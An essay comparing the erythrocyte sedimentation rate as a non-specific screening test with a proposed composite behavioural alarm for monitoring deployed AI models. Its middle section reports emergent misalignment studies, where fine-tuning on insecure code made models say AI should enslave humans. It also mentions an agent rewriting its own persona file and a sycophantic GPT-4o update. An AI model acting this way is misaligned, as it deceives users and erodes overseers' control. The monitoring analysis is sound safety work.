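# Can a slow, non-specific alarm like the erythrocyte sedimentation rate detect problems in deployed AI models?

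## What is the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, and what would match it in AI?

The erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR) is a blood test that measures how many millimetres red blood cells, or erythrocytes, fall in one hour in a standing tube of blood. Infection, inflammatory disease and cancer can each raise it, and so can pregnancy and old age. It is therefore a non-specific marker, meaning that a change in it does not identify the cause. The test is cheap and doctors have ordered it for about a century, but they still disagree about when it is worth ordering.

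Companies that run AI models face a similar difficulty. A model in public use can get worse for reasons nobody foresaw, and a test built to detect one fault will usually miss the others. Companies could also track a single slow number, computed from the model's behaviour across all its users, that rises when something is wrong. Engineers would then have to find the cause. Medicine has long experience with such a number in the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, and how much of that experience applies to AI depends on what corresponds to the blood, the tube and the healthy patient.

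### The test and its uses

The erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR) is measured from an ordinary blood sample. A technician mixes the blood with an anticoagulant to stop it clotting, fills a narrow upright tube (the Westergren tube) and leaves it for an hour. The red cells sink, and the result is the height in millimetres of the clear plasma above them. The cells fall faster when they clump together, and many illnesses raise the levels of proteins that make them clump. Brigden (1999), in *Clinical Utility of the Erythrocyte Sedimentation Rate*, warns that a tilted tube gives a falsely high reading and that a partly clotted sample may give a falsely low one.

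The Polish physician Edmund Biernacki described the test in 1897, after noticing that the speed of settling varied with a patient's general condition. In Sweden in 1918, Robin Fåhræus noticed that the blood of pregnant women settled visibly faster and proposed the measurement as a sign of pregnancy. Alf Westergren used it in 1921 to follow patients with tuberculosis, and laboratories still follow the standards he set.

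Doctors now use the ESR in three ways. It helps them diagnose a few diseases, chiefly temporal arteritis (an inflamed artery in the head that can cause blindness) and polymyalgia rheumatica (severe aching and stiffness around the neck, shoulders and hips). It also helps them monitor diseases they have already diagnosed, such as rheumatoid arthritis. Some also order it as a screen, to see whether anything is wrong with a patient who feels vaguely unwell or has no complaint.

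Only screening is relevant to the AI question, because in the other uses the doctor already has a particular disease in mind. Screening is also the use Brigden supports least. He finds no support in the literature for the ESR as a general screen for serious disease, though he says it may have some value as a "sickness index" in elderly people whose health has already changed.

### How to score a test that is sometimes wrong

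Suppose that 1,000 people take a screening test and that 50 of them are ill. The numbers here are invented.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test high | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Test normal | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the test flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that reflect a real problem, here 30 of 125, or 24%. The test is right for nine in ten healthy people, but about three in four alarms are false because healthy people far outnumber those with a problem.

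Positive predictive value therefore depends on how common illness is among the people tested. If 200 of the 1,000 were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 120 true alarms and 80 false ones, and the value would rise to 60%. A positive result is more likely to be correct if a doctor tests only patients with some sign of illness than if the doctor tests everybody.

"High" in the table means above a limit, and setting a limit requires a baseline, the value expected when nothing is wrong. For the ESR, the baseline varies with age and sex. In the ranges that Brigden reprints, the upper limit is 15 millimetres for a man under 50 and 30 for a woman over 50, so a reading of 25 would be high only for the man. Lowering the limit for everyone would catch more illness but also flag more healthy people. If a lower limit caught 40 of the 50 ill people in the table instead of 30, but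 also flagged 285 of the 950 healthy ones, sensitivity would be 80%, specificity would be 70%, and only one alarm in eight would be true.

For an AI model, the thousand cases would be periods of operation, such as a thousand weeks of service across many models, and the first column would hold the weeks in which something was wrong. That column is hard to fill in because weeks of traffic don't get a definitive test like a biopsy, and a week with a fault that users never report may be recorded as healthy. The table also omits detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. A model may serve millions of people during a fault, so a correct alarm that comes six weeks late may be worth very little.

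### What can go wrong when the weights stay the same

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. People use a deployed model, which is the weights together with the servers, settings, prompts and software around them. Chips and serving software run the weights, sometimes at reduced numerical precision to save money. Other software, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. Settings control things like how much randomness goes into the choice of words. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling the weights the "Core" and everything around them "Shells".

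*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, on a platform called OpenClaw. Each agent has a folder of text files holding its persona, working rules, tools and memory, and its model is one entry in a separate configuration. The experimenters could therefore swap the model and keep the files, or rewrite one file and keep the model.

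Deployed models can also degrade by accident. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained of worse answers. Simon Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's finding that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone". There were three bugs, in a service that ran across three hardware platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the trouble at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that mitigations for all the causes were in place on 12 September and that the incident was closed on the 17th.

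Instructions can also make a model perform worse. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) compares games that Claude models played with and without added strategic instructions. In a trust game, competitive instructions cut the rate of cooperation from about 95% to about 20%. That drop is too large to dismiss, although a model that cooperates less has not necessarily gotten worse. In Codenames, a word-guessing game, an instruction to link at least three words with every clue changed the clues as intended, but guessing accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, a small difference based on about ten games per condition. In chess, the model largely ignored its instructions.

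An agent may also rewrite its own harness. Jeong describes an agent on OpenClaw whose persona file changed 14 times in 30 days. The human operator made two of the edits, and the agent made the other twelve, including one that deleted the phrase "eager to please". A scan of the weights would not have detected these edits, because the weights had not changed.

Some declines come from a new version of the model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and gave in to them too easily. An alarm that monitored only the weights or only the servers would miss some of these faults. The main reason to monitor behaviour is that all of them could in principle show up there.

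### The AI counterpart, defined

The counterpart of the ESR is a composite alarm, a single number that combines several signals and triggers an investigation when it crosses a limit. At the end of each period, perhaps a week, the operator computes an index $S_t$ from the deployed model's aggregate behaviour. The signals are the share of tasks completed, how often users retry a request, complaints, refusals and answer length. The operator scores each signal so that a higher value is worse. Answers can become too short or too long, so the operator scores length by its distance from the usual length.

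The operator then compares the index with a baseline for the current usage mix $u_t$, meaning the shares of different tasks, users and settings in the traffic. The alarm goes off when

$$S_t - B(u_t) > L$$

where $B(u_t)$ is the value expected for that mix when nothing is wrong and $L$ is the limit.

Suppose the index is normally 100 and the allowed deviation from the expected value is 5. A large customer arrives with difficult programming work, on which users always retry more, so the expected value rises to 108. A reading of 110 then sets off no alarm, though it would have done so against the old baseline of 100.

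A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, falls outside this definition because it does not measure real traffic. Measurements taken within a single answer also fall outside it. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) proposes a "Fatigue Index" that combines several signals into one number while a model is writing a long text, so that software can call for a check as quality drops. The index does not identify a cause, but it covers only one text, while the ESR's counterpart would cover weeks of traffic. The paper also recommends inspecting the separate signals instead of relying on the total, which applies at least as much to a total taken over millions of conversations.

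In healthcare, *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring models capability by capability, on many measures, rather than with a single index. Staff cannot follow all those measures for all models by hand, so other language models and existing automated metrics would do the frequent, cheap screening, and people would review what they flag. A single index would be even easier to watch, but it would give reviewers much less information. That loss is serious because practitioners already struggle to find the root causes of problems that their monitors detect, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of work on older kinds of machine learning.

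The table below pairs parts of the blood test with parts of the AI alarm. "Stipulated" means that somebody has to choose the match, because nothing in the model determines it.

| Blood test | AI alarm | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | The deployed model | Partly; the operator decides where the "patient" ends |
| One blood sample | All traffic in one period | Stipulated |
| Millimetres fallen in an hour | An index of several signals | Stipulated; a designer picks the signals and their weights |
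| A slow response to illness | Averaging over the period | Stipulated |
| Many diseases raise the value | Many faults raise the value | Unproven |
| A limit set by age and sex | A baseline set by usage mix | Stipulated |
| Healthy people, who supply the limit | The same model's earlier periods | Weak; those periods may contain faults |
| A biopsy, which tests for one disease | A test for one named fault | Yes |

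The ESR is slow mainly because of how the body responds to inflammation, not because the test takes an hour. The value starts to rise only a day or two after inflammation begins and can take weeks or months to come down, and no laboratory can shorten that lag. The lag in an AI index comes from the length of the averaging period, which the operator can change.

Age is the loosest match. Weights do not age, so the time since a model's release is a poor counterpart. The usage mix is a better one because it changes what the signals look like in a model with no faults. Unlike a patient's age, however, the usage mix can be changed by the fault itself. People who get bad programming answers may stop asking programming questions, which would shift the baseline.

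### Medical frameworks for AI models

Several writers have borrowed from medicine to describe AI faults, mostly from its catalogues of disorders. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) is an early example. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, sorts AI failures into 32 dysfunctions. Live Science's *There are 32 different ways AI can go rogue, scientists say* summarizes these as ranging from invented answers to complete misalignment with human values. Such a catalogue helps people name a problem they have already noticed, whereas the ESR helps them notice that there is one.

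*Model Medicine*, published in March 2026, is the most ambitious of these frameworks and the closest to the idea of a routine check-up. In it, Jihoon Jeong, a physician who works in a computer science department in South Korea, lays out fifteen subdisciplines, from model anatomy to model epidemiology. He calls preventive medicine the least developed of the clinical branches, and under it he gives one sentence to "periodic health profiling", which would track a model's condition over time. Elsewhere he says such tracking might include repeated scans of a model's internals and repeated behavioural profiles. He acknowledges that the protocols and baselines for it do not exist, and the paper does not test any marker like the ESR.

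It does test a tool for examining the internals of small models. One of the tool's scans, which Jeong describes as a screening tool, combines several signs of abnormal processing. He first tried it on Google's Gemma-2-2B, which he chose to represent a healthy model. The anomaly scores were elevated but even across the model's layers, and he read this as consistent with a well-trained model. He may be right, but without a range of normal scores for comparison, the same result could have supported a worse verdict. Jeong acknowledges this problem under the heading "The Absence of Normal", where he writes that his earlier experiments compared models with one another without establishing what a healthy one looks like. When he scanned three models from different companies, which ones seemed abnormal depended on which he used as the reference. His solution is to compare a model with its own earlier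 or undisturbed state, which is also how the definition above sets its baseline.

Jeong also argues that no single tool can diagnose a model. That objection doesn't apply to an ESR-like number, which makes no diagnosis, but his later data suggest a harder problem for any single combined score. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, profiled the behaviour of ten small models, each in one minimal configuration. Among the nine instruction-trained models, those that coped better with heavy or contradictory information tended to be worse at resisting false premises (a correlation of −0.48). Nine models are too few to establish the pattern. If it is real, a score that averages the two abilities can stay level while one improves and the other declines. Jeong leaves for future work the question of whether a model's profile holds steady from one version to the next.

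## Why do so many diseases raise one number, and do AI faults share a pathway?

Different diseases can all raise the ESR because the body responds to many kinds of damage with the same change in the blood. Monitoring a deployed AI model with a single number would be much easier to justify if the model's faults also had a common effect.

### From injury to faster settling

When bacteria invade a tissue, or the immune system attacks a joint, immune cells at the site release signalling proteins. The most important one here is interleukin-6, which travels in the blood to the liver. Liver cells then make more fibrinogen, the protein that forms the mesh of a blood clot, and less albumin. Doctors call this the acute-phase response.

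Red cells normally repel each other because they carry a negative charge. Fibrinogen helps them overcome this repulsion and stack face to face, like coins in a roll. Antibodies, which also increase in many long illnesses, add to the effect. The stacks join into larger clumps, which settle faster.

The usual explanation for the last step treats each clump as a separate falling object. By Stokes' law, the speed of a small falling sphere grows with the square of its diameter, so a clump twice as wide falls four times as fast. *The physics of Erythrocyte Sedimentation Rate* (2019) follows this approach and calculates the rate from the number of red cells that bind together.

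Darras, Dasanna and colleagues (2021) argue in *Erythrocyte sedimentation* that red cells in normal blood settle as one soft gel rather than as separate clumps, and that this gel cracks and collapses under its own weight while plasma escapes upward through the resulting channels. They let blood from healthy volunteers stand in small containers and varied the share of its volume that red cells occupied. Below about 25%, the boundary between cells and plasma was blurred, as expected if separate clumps fall at different speeds. Above that it was sharp, and red cells occupy 35% to 50% of normal blood. In their computer simulations of a few hundred flexible cells, the largest cluster always stretched across the whole simulated space once the share reached 30%.

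Their model gives the speed at which the top of the gel sinks:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\frac{\Delta\rho\, g\, a^2}{\kappa_0\, \eta}\cdot\frac{(\phi_m-\phi)^3}{\phi\,(1-\phi)}$$

Here $h$ is the height of the gel, $\phi$ is the share of its volume that cells occupy, and $\phi_m$ is the share at which plasma can no longer flow, about 0.86 in their data. $a$ is the typical pore width, $\eta$ is the viscosity of the plasma, $\Delta\rho$ is the difference in density between cells and plasma, $g$ is gravity, and $\kappa_0$ depends on the shape of the pores. The gel collapses faster when its pores are wider and its cells are less tightly packed. The model fitted 16 samples well, although the researchers had to add a delay before the collapse begins, which was longer in samples with a larger share of cells.

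The volunteers were healthy, so these experiments tested the effect of cell volume, not of raised fibrinogen. The theory also has trouble explaining fibrinogen's effect. In earlier models of collapsing gels, stronger attraction between the particles slows the collapse, but in blood it speeds settling. The formula could accommodate this if stronger attraction opened wider channels, but Darras and colleagues leave the question to a companion paper. The gel account has since gained some support, and *Early stage of erythrocyte sedimentation rate test*, by John, Kaestner and colleagues, builds on it. Which account is right matters little for screening, because in both of them illness affects settling through the stickiness of the cells.

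### Why the number lags behind the illness

The liver adds fibrinogen to the blood and the body steadily removes it. If the liver makes an amount $P$ each day and the body removes a fixed fraction $k$ of what is there, the concentration $C$ follows

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = P - kC$$

When production changes, the gap between the concentration and its new level halves with each half-life, which is about four days for fibrinogen.

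The liver also produces C-reactive protein (CRP) in the acute-phase response, but CRP has a half-life of only about 19 hours, and laboratories measure its concentration directly instead of waiting for cells to fall. If production of CRP and fibrinogen jumped to a higher level and stayed there, after one day CRP would be 58% of the way to its new level and fibrinogen only 16%. If production later returned to normal, four days after that half of the extra fibrinogen would still be in the blood, but only about 3% of the extra CRP. Real production changes more gradually, and some antibodies last for about three weeks, which helps explain why the ESR can stay high for weeks or months after an illness has passed.

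CRP is also non-specific, because it comes from the same acute-phase response. So the ESR is non-specific because many diseases trigger that response, but its slowness has a separate cause, which is the proteins it depends on.

### What moves the ESR without inflammation

Pregnancy raises the ESR in healthy women by raising fibrinogen. Anaemia, a shortage of red cells or of the haemoglobin in them, raises the ESR even when fibrinogen is unchanged. A gel that is 35% cells should start to sink about twice as fast as one that is 45% cells, according to the formula above with $\phi_m$ at 0.86. An excess of red cells lowers the ESR. The sickle-shaped cells of sickle-cell disease stack badly, which can also keep the ESR low.

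Pregnancy can make the sedimentation rate misleading because it causes the same protein change as illness, and anaemia can do so because it alters how the blood behaves in the tube. An AI index could mislead in both ways. Harder tasks would make users retry more even if the model had no fault, and changing what counts as a retry would change the index even if users behaved as before.

### Users' reactions as the common effect

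AI faults converge most obviously outside the model, in what users do next. A request sent to the wrong server, a badly worded instruction in the harness and a poor new version of the weights are unrelated causes, but each can leave a user with an answer that doesn't work. The user then rephrases the request, complains or gives up, whether or not the operator foresaw the fault. In 2025, three separate bugs affecting Claude led to the same kind of complaint.

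This is a good argument for putting retries, complaints and abandoned sessions into the index, but these signals fall short of the acute-phase response in two ways. First, people retry and leave for many other reasons, such as slow servers or a new page layout, and do neither when a wrong answer looks right. Second, the liver amplifies a local injury into a change throughout the blood, whereas an average over all users dilutes a fault that affects only some of them.

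### Emergent misalignment: one narrow fault, many bad behaviours

The experimental evidence for a shared pathway inside the model is better, though only for one kind of fault. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer contained code with a security hole and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions it did so 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The figure was about 50% when they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

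They also trained comparison models, some on secure code and some on the same insecure code but with the user in the training examples asking for it, for instance for teaching. Neither group showed the effect, so the harmful content alone cannot explain it. The size of the effect is less certain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the eight questions were chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

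In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of it on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to find which of 2.1 million features had become more active. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity separated the misaligned models from the others without error.

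The same feature also rose early. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, models gave misaligned answers once bad health advice made up 25% of the data, or insecure code 75%. The feature was clearly more active at 5%, while the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored 0% on the main misalignment test. This is the closest thing in AI research to a marker that rises before anyone notices symptoms. However, the researchers picked the feature because it tracked a problem they already knew about, and they compared models before and after a short round of training, which is an easier test than months of changes to a commercial model would be. The faults also activated some different features. Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

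Two later papers make a stronger case for a shared mechanism. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) started with one model of 14 billion parameters, before any harmful training. He ran the same answers through it twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded how the internal activity differed. The differences in four unrelated fields, including code, overlapped more than 600 times as much as random ones would. When he removed this component throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the original model raised the rate as high as 45.4%. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit it was being trained on, which partly explains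 the drop to zero.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each copy they ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between words, by how much they pushed the model toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five of every copy. The researchers then replaced each copy's top five with the original model's versions:

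| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for finance and sports and modest for medicine. It rests on only nine questions, each answered 16 times per condition.

### The case against a general pathway

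All three datasets consist of bad advice, so they may share heads because they are similar. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested datasets that differ more. From each fine-tuned model they extracted a "misalignment direction", the average difference in internal activity that goes with misaligned answers. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the open model Olmo, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, and −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code.

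The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If all such faults shared a pathway, both removals should have lowered the rate. A monitor calibrated on one fault could therefore give a misleading reading on another.

Li and colleagues also question the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. That idea underlies "persona vectors", which other researchers calculate from the difference in a model's activity under evil and kind instructions. Li and colleagues found that misaligned answers became rarer as questions moved further from the training data, as measured inside the original model, whereas a change in the model's whole character should produce such answers more or less everywhere. The average correlation between distance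 and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is based on averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so the link for a single question is probably weaker. The result is awkward for an operator because the same fault would produce a high or low reading depending on what people were asking.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed significant misalignment in both runs. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the task before it began, so the researchers recommend stopping training early. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because misalignment was detectable in their 32-billion-parameter model while it was still improving at the task. The two groups used different models and training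 schedules, and the disagreement is unresolved.

I think the evidence supports a partly shared pathway.

Similar kinds of bad data act on the same parts of a model. The "toxic persona" feature rose after training on insecure code as well as on bad advice, which suggests that different kinds of bad data sometimes do so too. But all these experiments concern harmful training, which changes the weights, so they give no reason to expect the same features to rise when a server fails or somebody edits a prompt.

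### Do bad behaviours rise together?

Behaviours that share a cause should vary together. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of correction, using 904 test conversations. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54. A single factor explained 60.2% of the variation, and the next explained only 7.8%. The exception was self-preservation, which was slightly negatively related to the common factor (−0.113).

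These figures compare different models at one time, but an alarm has to follow one model over time, so they support a single number less strongly than they seem to. Taller people tend to weigh more, for example, but gaining weight does not make a person taller. Petrova and Burden note that behaviours could correlate across models simply because some companies put more work into all of them. General ability also accounts for about half of the variation in the common factor, judging by the 19 models for which they had a capability score. The sample of 24 models is also small for an analysis of 37 behaviours.

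### The Fatigue Index

The Fatigue Index, from *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, follows a model over time, though only within one text. It combines three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1 so that higher is worse:

$$FI_t = 0.40\,A_t + 0.35\,E_t + 0.25\,D_t$$

$A_t$ rises as the model attends less to the original prompt. $E_t$ rises when entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word, goes above or below a normal range. $D_t$ measures how far the model's internal representation has moved from where it was at the end of the prompt.

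The main tests used OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, and 27,405 texts of at most 120 tokens (words or pieces of words). Over whole texts, the index correlated with repetition at 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the dataset. Over the first 20 tokens, the correlation was only about 0.4, so the index gives little early warning. To see whether combining the signals helped, the researchers compared how well each score separated the most repetitive quarter of the texts from the rest (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The index scored 0.976, entropy alone 0.954 and drift alone 0.929. Attention alone scored 0.307, worse than chance, although it has the largest weight in the formula. Combining the signals therefore added little to using entropy alone. Repetitive text also tends to have low entropy, so the index partly measures the repetition it is meant to predict.

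False alarms are a bigger problem. With a single limit, the alert switched on or off about 20 times per text. Using one limit for switching on (0.50) and a lower one for switching off (0.40) reduced this to fewer than two, which makes the alert steadier but not more accurate. The average index in these tests was above 0.8, so the alert would have been on during much of an ordinary text. The paper doesn't report the alert's specificity, and it warns that the task can push entropy out of the normal range even when nothing is wrong.

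Its most relevant result for deployed models is that running a model at 4-bit precision instead of 16-bit disturbed entropy but left attention and drift almost unchanged. If this holds up, a serving change and an overlong text can both disturb entropy. The evidence is thin because the researchers had to reconstruct the 4-bit entropy curve after a plotting error.

### Faults with nothing in common

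The opposing view is that most faults in serving and in the harness are unrelated. A search tool that times out lowers the share of completed tasks. A bug that cuts off the start of long conversations makes answers contradict what the user said earlier. A stray instruction to be brief shortens the answers. Nothing in the model corresponds to the liver, which responds to very different injuries by making the same protein. An index that adds up these signals would cover all three faults, but only because a designer thought to include each signal. It would miss a fault that moved none of them.

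This view is the more convincing one for what happens inside the model, but it is weaker for how users react, since all three faults can annoy the same user in the same way. An operator could introduce known faults into a copy of the model, replay old requests through it and record whether the faults change its answers and internal activity in a common way. Testing users' reactions would need a small trial on live traffic, because replayed requests have no user to retry or complain.

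## How well does the sedimentation rate work as a screen?

Many diseases raise the ESR by the same route, so one test can detect many of them. However, many ill people have a normal reading, and many people with a high reading have no disease that explains it. The best figures on both problems come from British general practice.

### The UK cohort

Watson, Salisbury and colleagues (2019), in *Added value and cascade effects of inflammatory marker tests*, used anonymised records from general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). They began with 160,000 adults who had a blood test for inflammation in 2014, either ESR, CRP or plasma viscosity (how thick the plasma is). They removed anyone diagnosed with cancer, autoimmune disease or chronic infection in the previous two years, or with an acute infection in the previous 30 days. Any disease recorded afterwards in the remaining 136,961 patients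 was therefore probably new. For comparison they took people of the same age and sex, from the same practices, who had no such test that year, which left 37,539 after exclusions.

A patient counted as ill if the records showed a cancer or an autoimmune condition within a year of the test, or an infection within a month. Everyone else counted as well, including people with heart disease, which the study left out. For the 79,430 patients who had an ESR, with limits that depended on age and sex, the results were:

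| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR raised | 2,780 | 15,589 | 18,369 |
| ESR normal | 3,840 | 57,221 | 61,061 |
| Total | 6,620 | 72,810 | 79,430 |

The sedimentation rate had a sensitivity of 42.0% and a specificity of 78.6%, so it missed more than half of the ill patients and flagged about a fifth of the others. It detected 51.9% of autoimmune conditions, 42.5% of cancers and 33.7% of infections. CRP, which rises faster, detected 44.4% of infections.

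These figures may slightly overstate the test's accuracy. When a marker was high, GPs may have looked harder for an infection or been more careful to record one. The records also don't show why each GP ordered the test, so the cohort mixes patients with a suspected disease and patients who just felt tired. Tiredness was slightly more common among patients whose markers were normal.

### From accuracy to the chance of disease

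Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change the estimated chance of disease. It is simplest in odds, the number of ill people for each person who is not ill:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a result occurs in ill people than in others. For a raised ESR it is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, and for a normal ESR it is the miss rate divided by the specificity:

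$$LR_{+} = \frac{0.420}{1-0.786} \approx 1.96 \qquad LR_{-} = \frac{1-0.420}{0.786} \approx 0.74$$

Of these patients, 8.3% were ill, so the odds of disease before the test were about 1 to 11. A raised ESR roughly doubled those odds, bringing the chance of disease to 15.1%. A normal ESR cut the odds by about a quarter, bringing the chance to 6.3%.

Now suppose a doctor tests 100,000 people, of whom only 0.5% are ill, and the accuracy stays the same. The test flags 210 of the 500 ill people and about 21,300 of the 99,500 others, so only about 1% of the people it flags are ill.

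An operator who reads an index every week may be in this second position, because weeks with serious faults are probably rare. If the index had the ESR's specificity, a model with no faults would set off about 11 alarms a year. The operator could avoid most of these by raising the limit, but would then miss more than the 58% of problems that the ESR misses.

### The doctor's suspicion

Patients whose inflammatory markers were all normal still developed more disease (6.0%) than untested people (3.4%), so a GP's decision to order the test was itself a sign of illness. In this cohort, that decision was about as informative as the ESR result. Tested patients had 2.6 times the odds of disease of untested people, and patients with a raised ESR had 2.7 times the odds of patients with a normal one.

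Part of the first gap probably exists because GPs examine tested patients more closely and so find more disease. But repeat tests show a similar pattern. Among patients with a raised marker, those whose second test was normal had disease more often (18.6%) than those who never had a second test (12.5%). Watson and colleagues suggest that GPs repeated the test when they already suspected something. Cancer, however, was less common after a normal repeat test than without a repeat.

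Software computes a weekly AI index whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The index therefore lacks the prior suspicion that makes the ESR much more useful when a doctor orders it.

### What false alarms cost

For every 1,000 patients who had any of the three markers tested, about 42 had a raised result and a disease, 43 had a disease but normal results, and 236 had a false positive. Over the next six months, patients with false positives saw their GP 10.3 times on average, compared with 7.3 times for patients who were well and had normal results. Across all 236 patients with false positives, that difference adds up to 710 extra GP appointments. The same calculation gives 229 extra appointments for taking blood and 24 extra referrals to specialists.

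That is about 17 extra GP appointments for each true positive, and the GP would have found some of those cases without the test. The calculation assumes that the two groups differed only in their test results. Some patients classed as false positives may have had an illness that the study didn't count, which may have justified their extra appointments.

False alarms matter less for an AI company than for a health service. Doctors test millions of patients, while a company might monitor a few dozen models, so its engineers could perhaps investigate a false alarm every month. They would be less willing if each investigation were as open-ended as those GPs describe.

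### "Fishing"

In *'I'm fishing really'* (2016), Watson, de Salis and colleagues interviewed 26 GPs and nurse practitioners in the Bristol area and went through recent test results with them. Many ordered inflammatory marker tests for patients with vague symptoms without suspecting a particular disease, which one of them called "fishing". Another said CRP was the closest thing to a "nothing wrong at all" test. They often expected a normal result and wanted it to reassure themselves as well as the patient.

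The clinicians also found very high results easy to deal with, but they had trouble with slightly raised results in people who felt vaguely unwell. Most repeated the test, but they disagreed about how long to wait and what to do next. One GP described ordering more and more random investigations until a whole-body scan seemed the only thing left. The markers rarely revealed a disease that the clinician would otherwise have missed. The exceptions included a case of tuberculosis and an abscess deep in the throat, both in patients with markedly raised results.

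The cohort gives little support for treating a normal ESR as reassuring. Of the patients with a normal ESR, 93.7% had none of the diseases counted, compared with 91.7% of all the patients. In the University of Exeter's *The inflammatory marker test is not sufficient to rule out serious conditions*, the team behind both studies asks GPs to stop using inflammatory markers to rule out serious disease and calls for a review of the national guidelines that recommend this use for chronic fatigue and irritable bowel syndrome.

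Managers could make the same mistake with an AI index that signals no problems. If a model is healthy in 95% of weeks, an index that never signals a problem will be right in 95% of weeks, and managers may come to trust it for that reason.

### Does a second marker help?

GPs often order two markers together, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. Watson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Use of multiple inflammatory marker tests in primary care*, tested this hope in the same cohort, where 38.8% of patients had more than one marker measured at once. The pair of tests can count as positive either when both are raised or when at least one is:

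| Rule for a positive result | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR raised | 42.0% | 78.6% | 15.1% |
| CRP raised | 45.6% | 78.8% | 17.4% |
| Both raised | 32.1% | 89.3% | 23.0% |
| At least one raised | 56.0% | 69.2% | 15.4% |

Requiring both ESR and C-reactive protein (CRP) to be abnormal gives fewer false alarms but misses more disease, and accepting either one does the reverse. Moving the limit of a single test would have much the same effect, so the pair should be judged by whether it separates ill patients from well ones better than one test does, whatever the limit. This is usually measured by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. After accounting for age and sex, this area was 0.682 for CRP alone and 0.688 for CRP and ESR together. Watson and colleagues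 doubt that a gain this small matters to patients. Several normal markers were also barely more reassuring than one, since 94.1% of patients with several were free of the diseases counted, compared with 94.0% of patients with one.

The second marker adds so little because both rise in the same acute-phase response. If the ESR and CRP missed ill patients independently, at least one would have been raised in about 68% of ill patients, but the actual figure was 56%. GPs also had to interpret many contradictory results, since 21.2% of patients tested for several markers had one raised and one normal.

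A composite alarm that combines retries, complaints and abandoned sessions may carry little more information than one of those signals alone, because all three depend on users noticing a bad answer. A signal that users do not control, such as whether generated code passes its tests, might add more even if it were less accurate on its own.

### Why a Dutch study found better results

The ESR did much better in an earlier study, *Het onderscheidend vermogen van de BSE-bepaling in de dagelijkse praktijk* (Dinant, Knottnerus and Van Wersch, 1992), first published in English in 1991. Nine GPs in the Netherlands enrolled 362 patients with a new complaint that the GP thought warranted an ESR. Three months later, a researcher established each diagnosis from an interview, the GP's notes and any letters from specialists. With a cut-off of 27 millimetres, sensitivity was 53%, specificity 94% and positive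 predictive value 48%.

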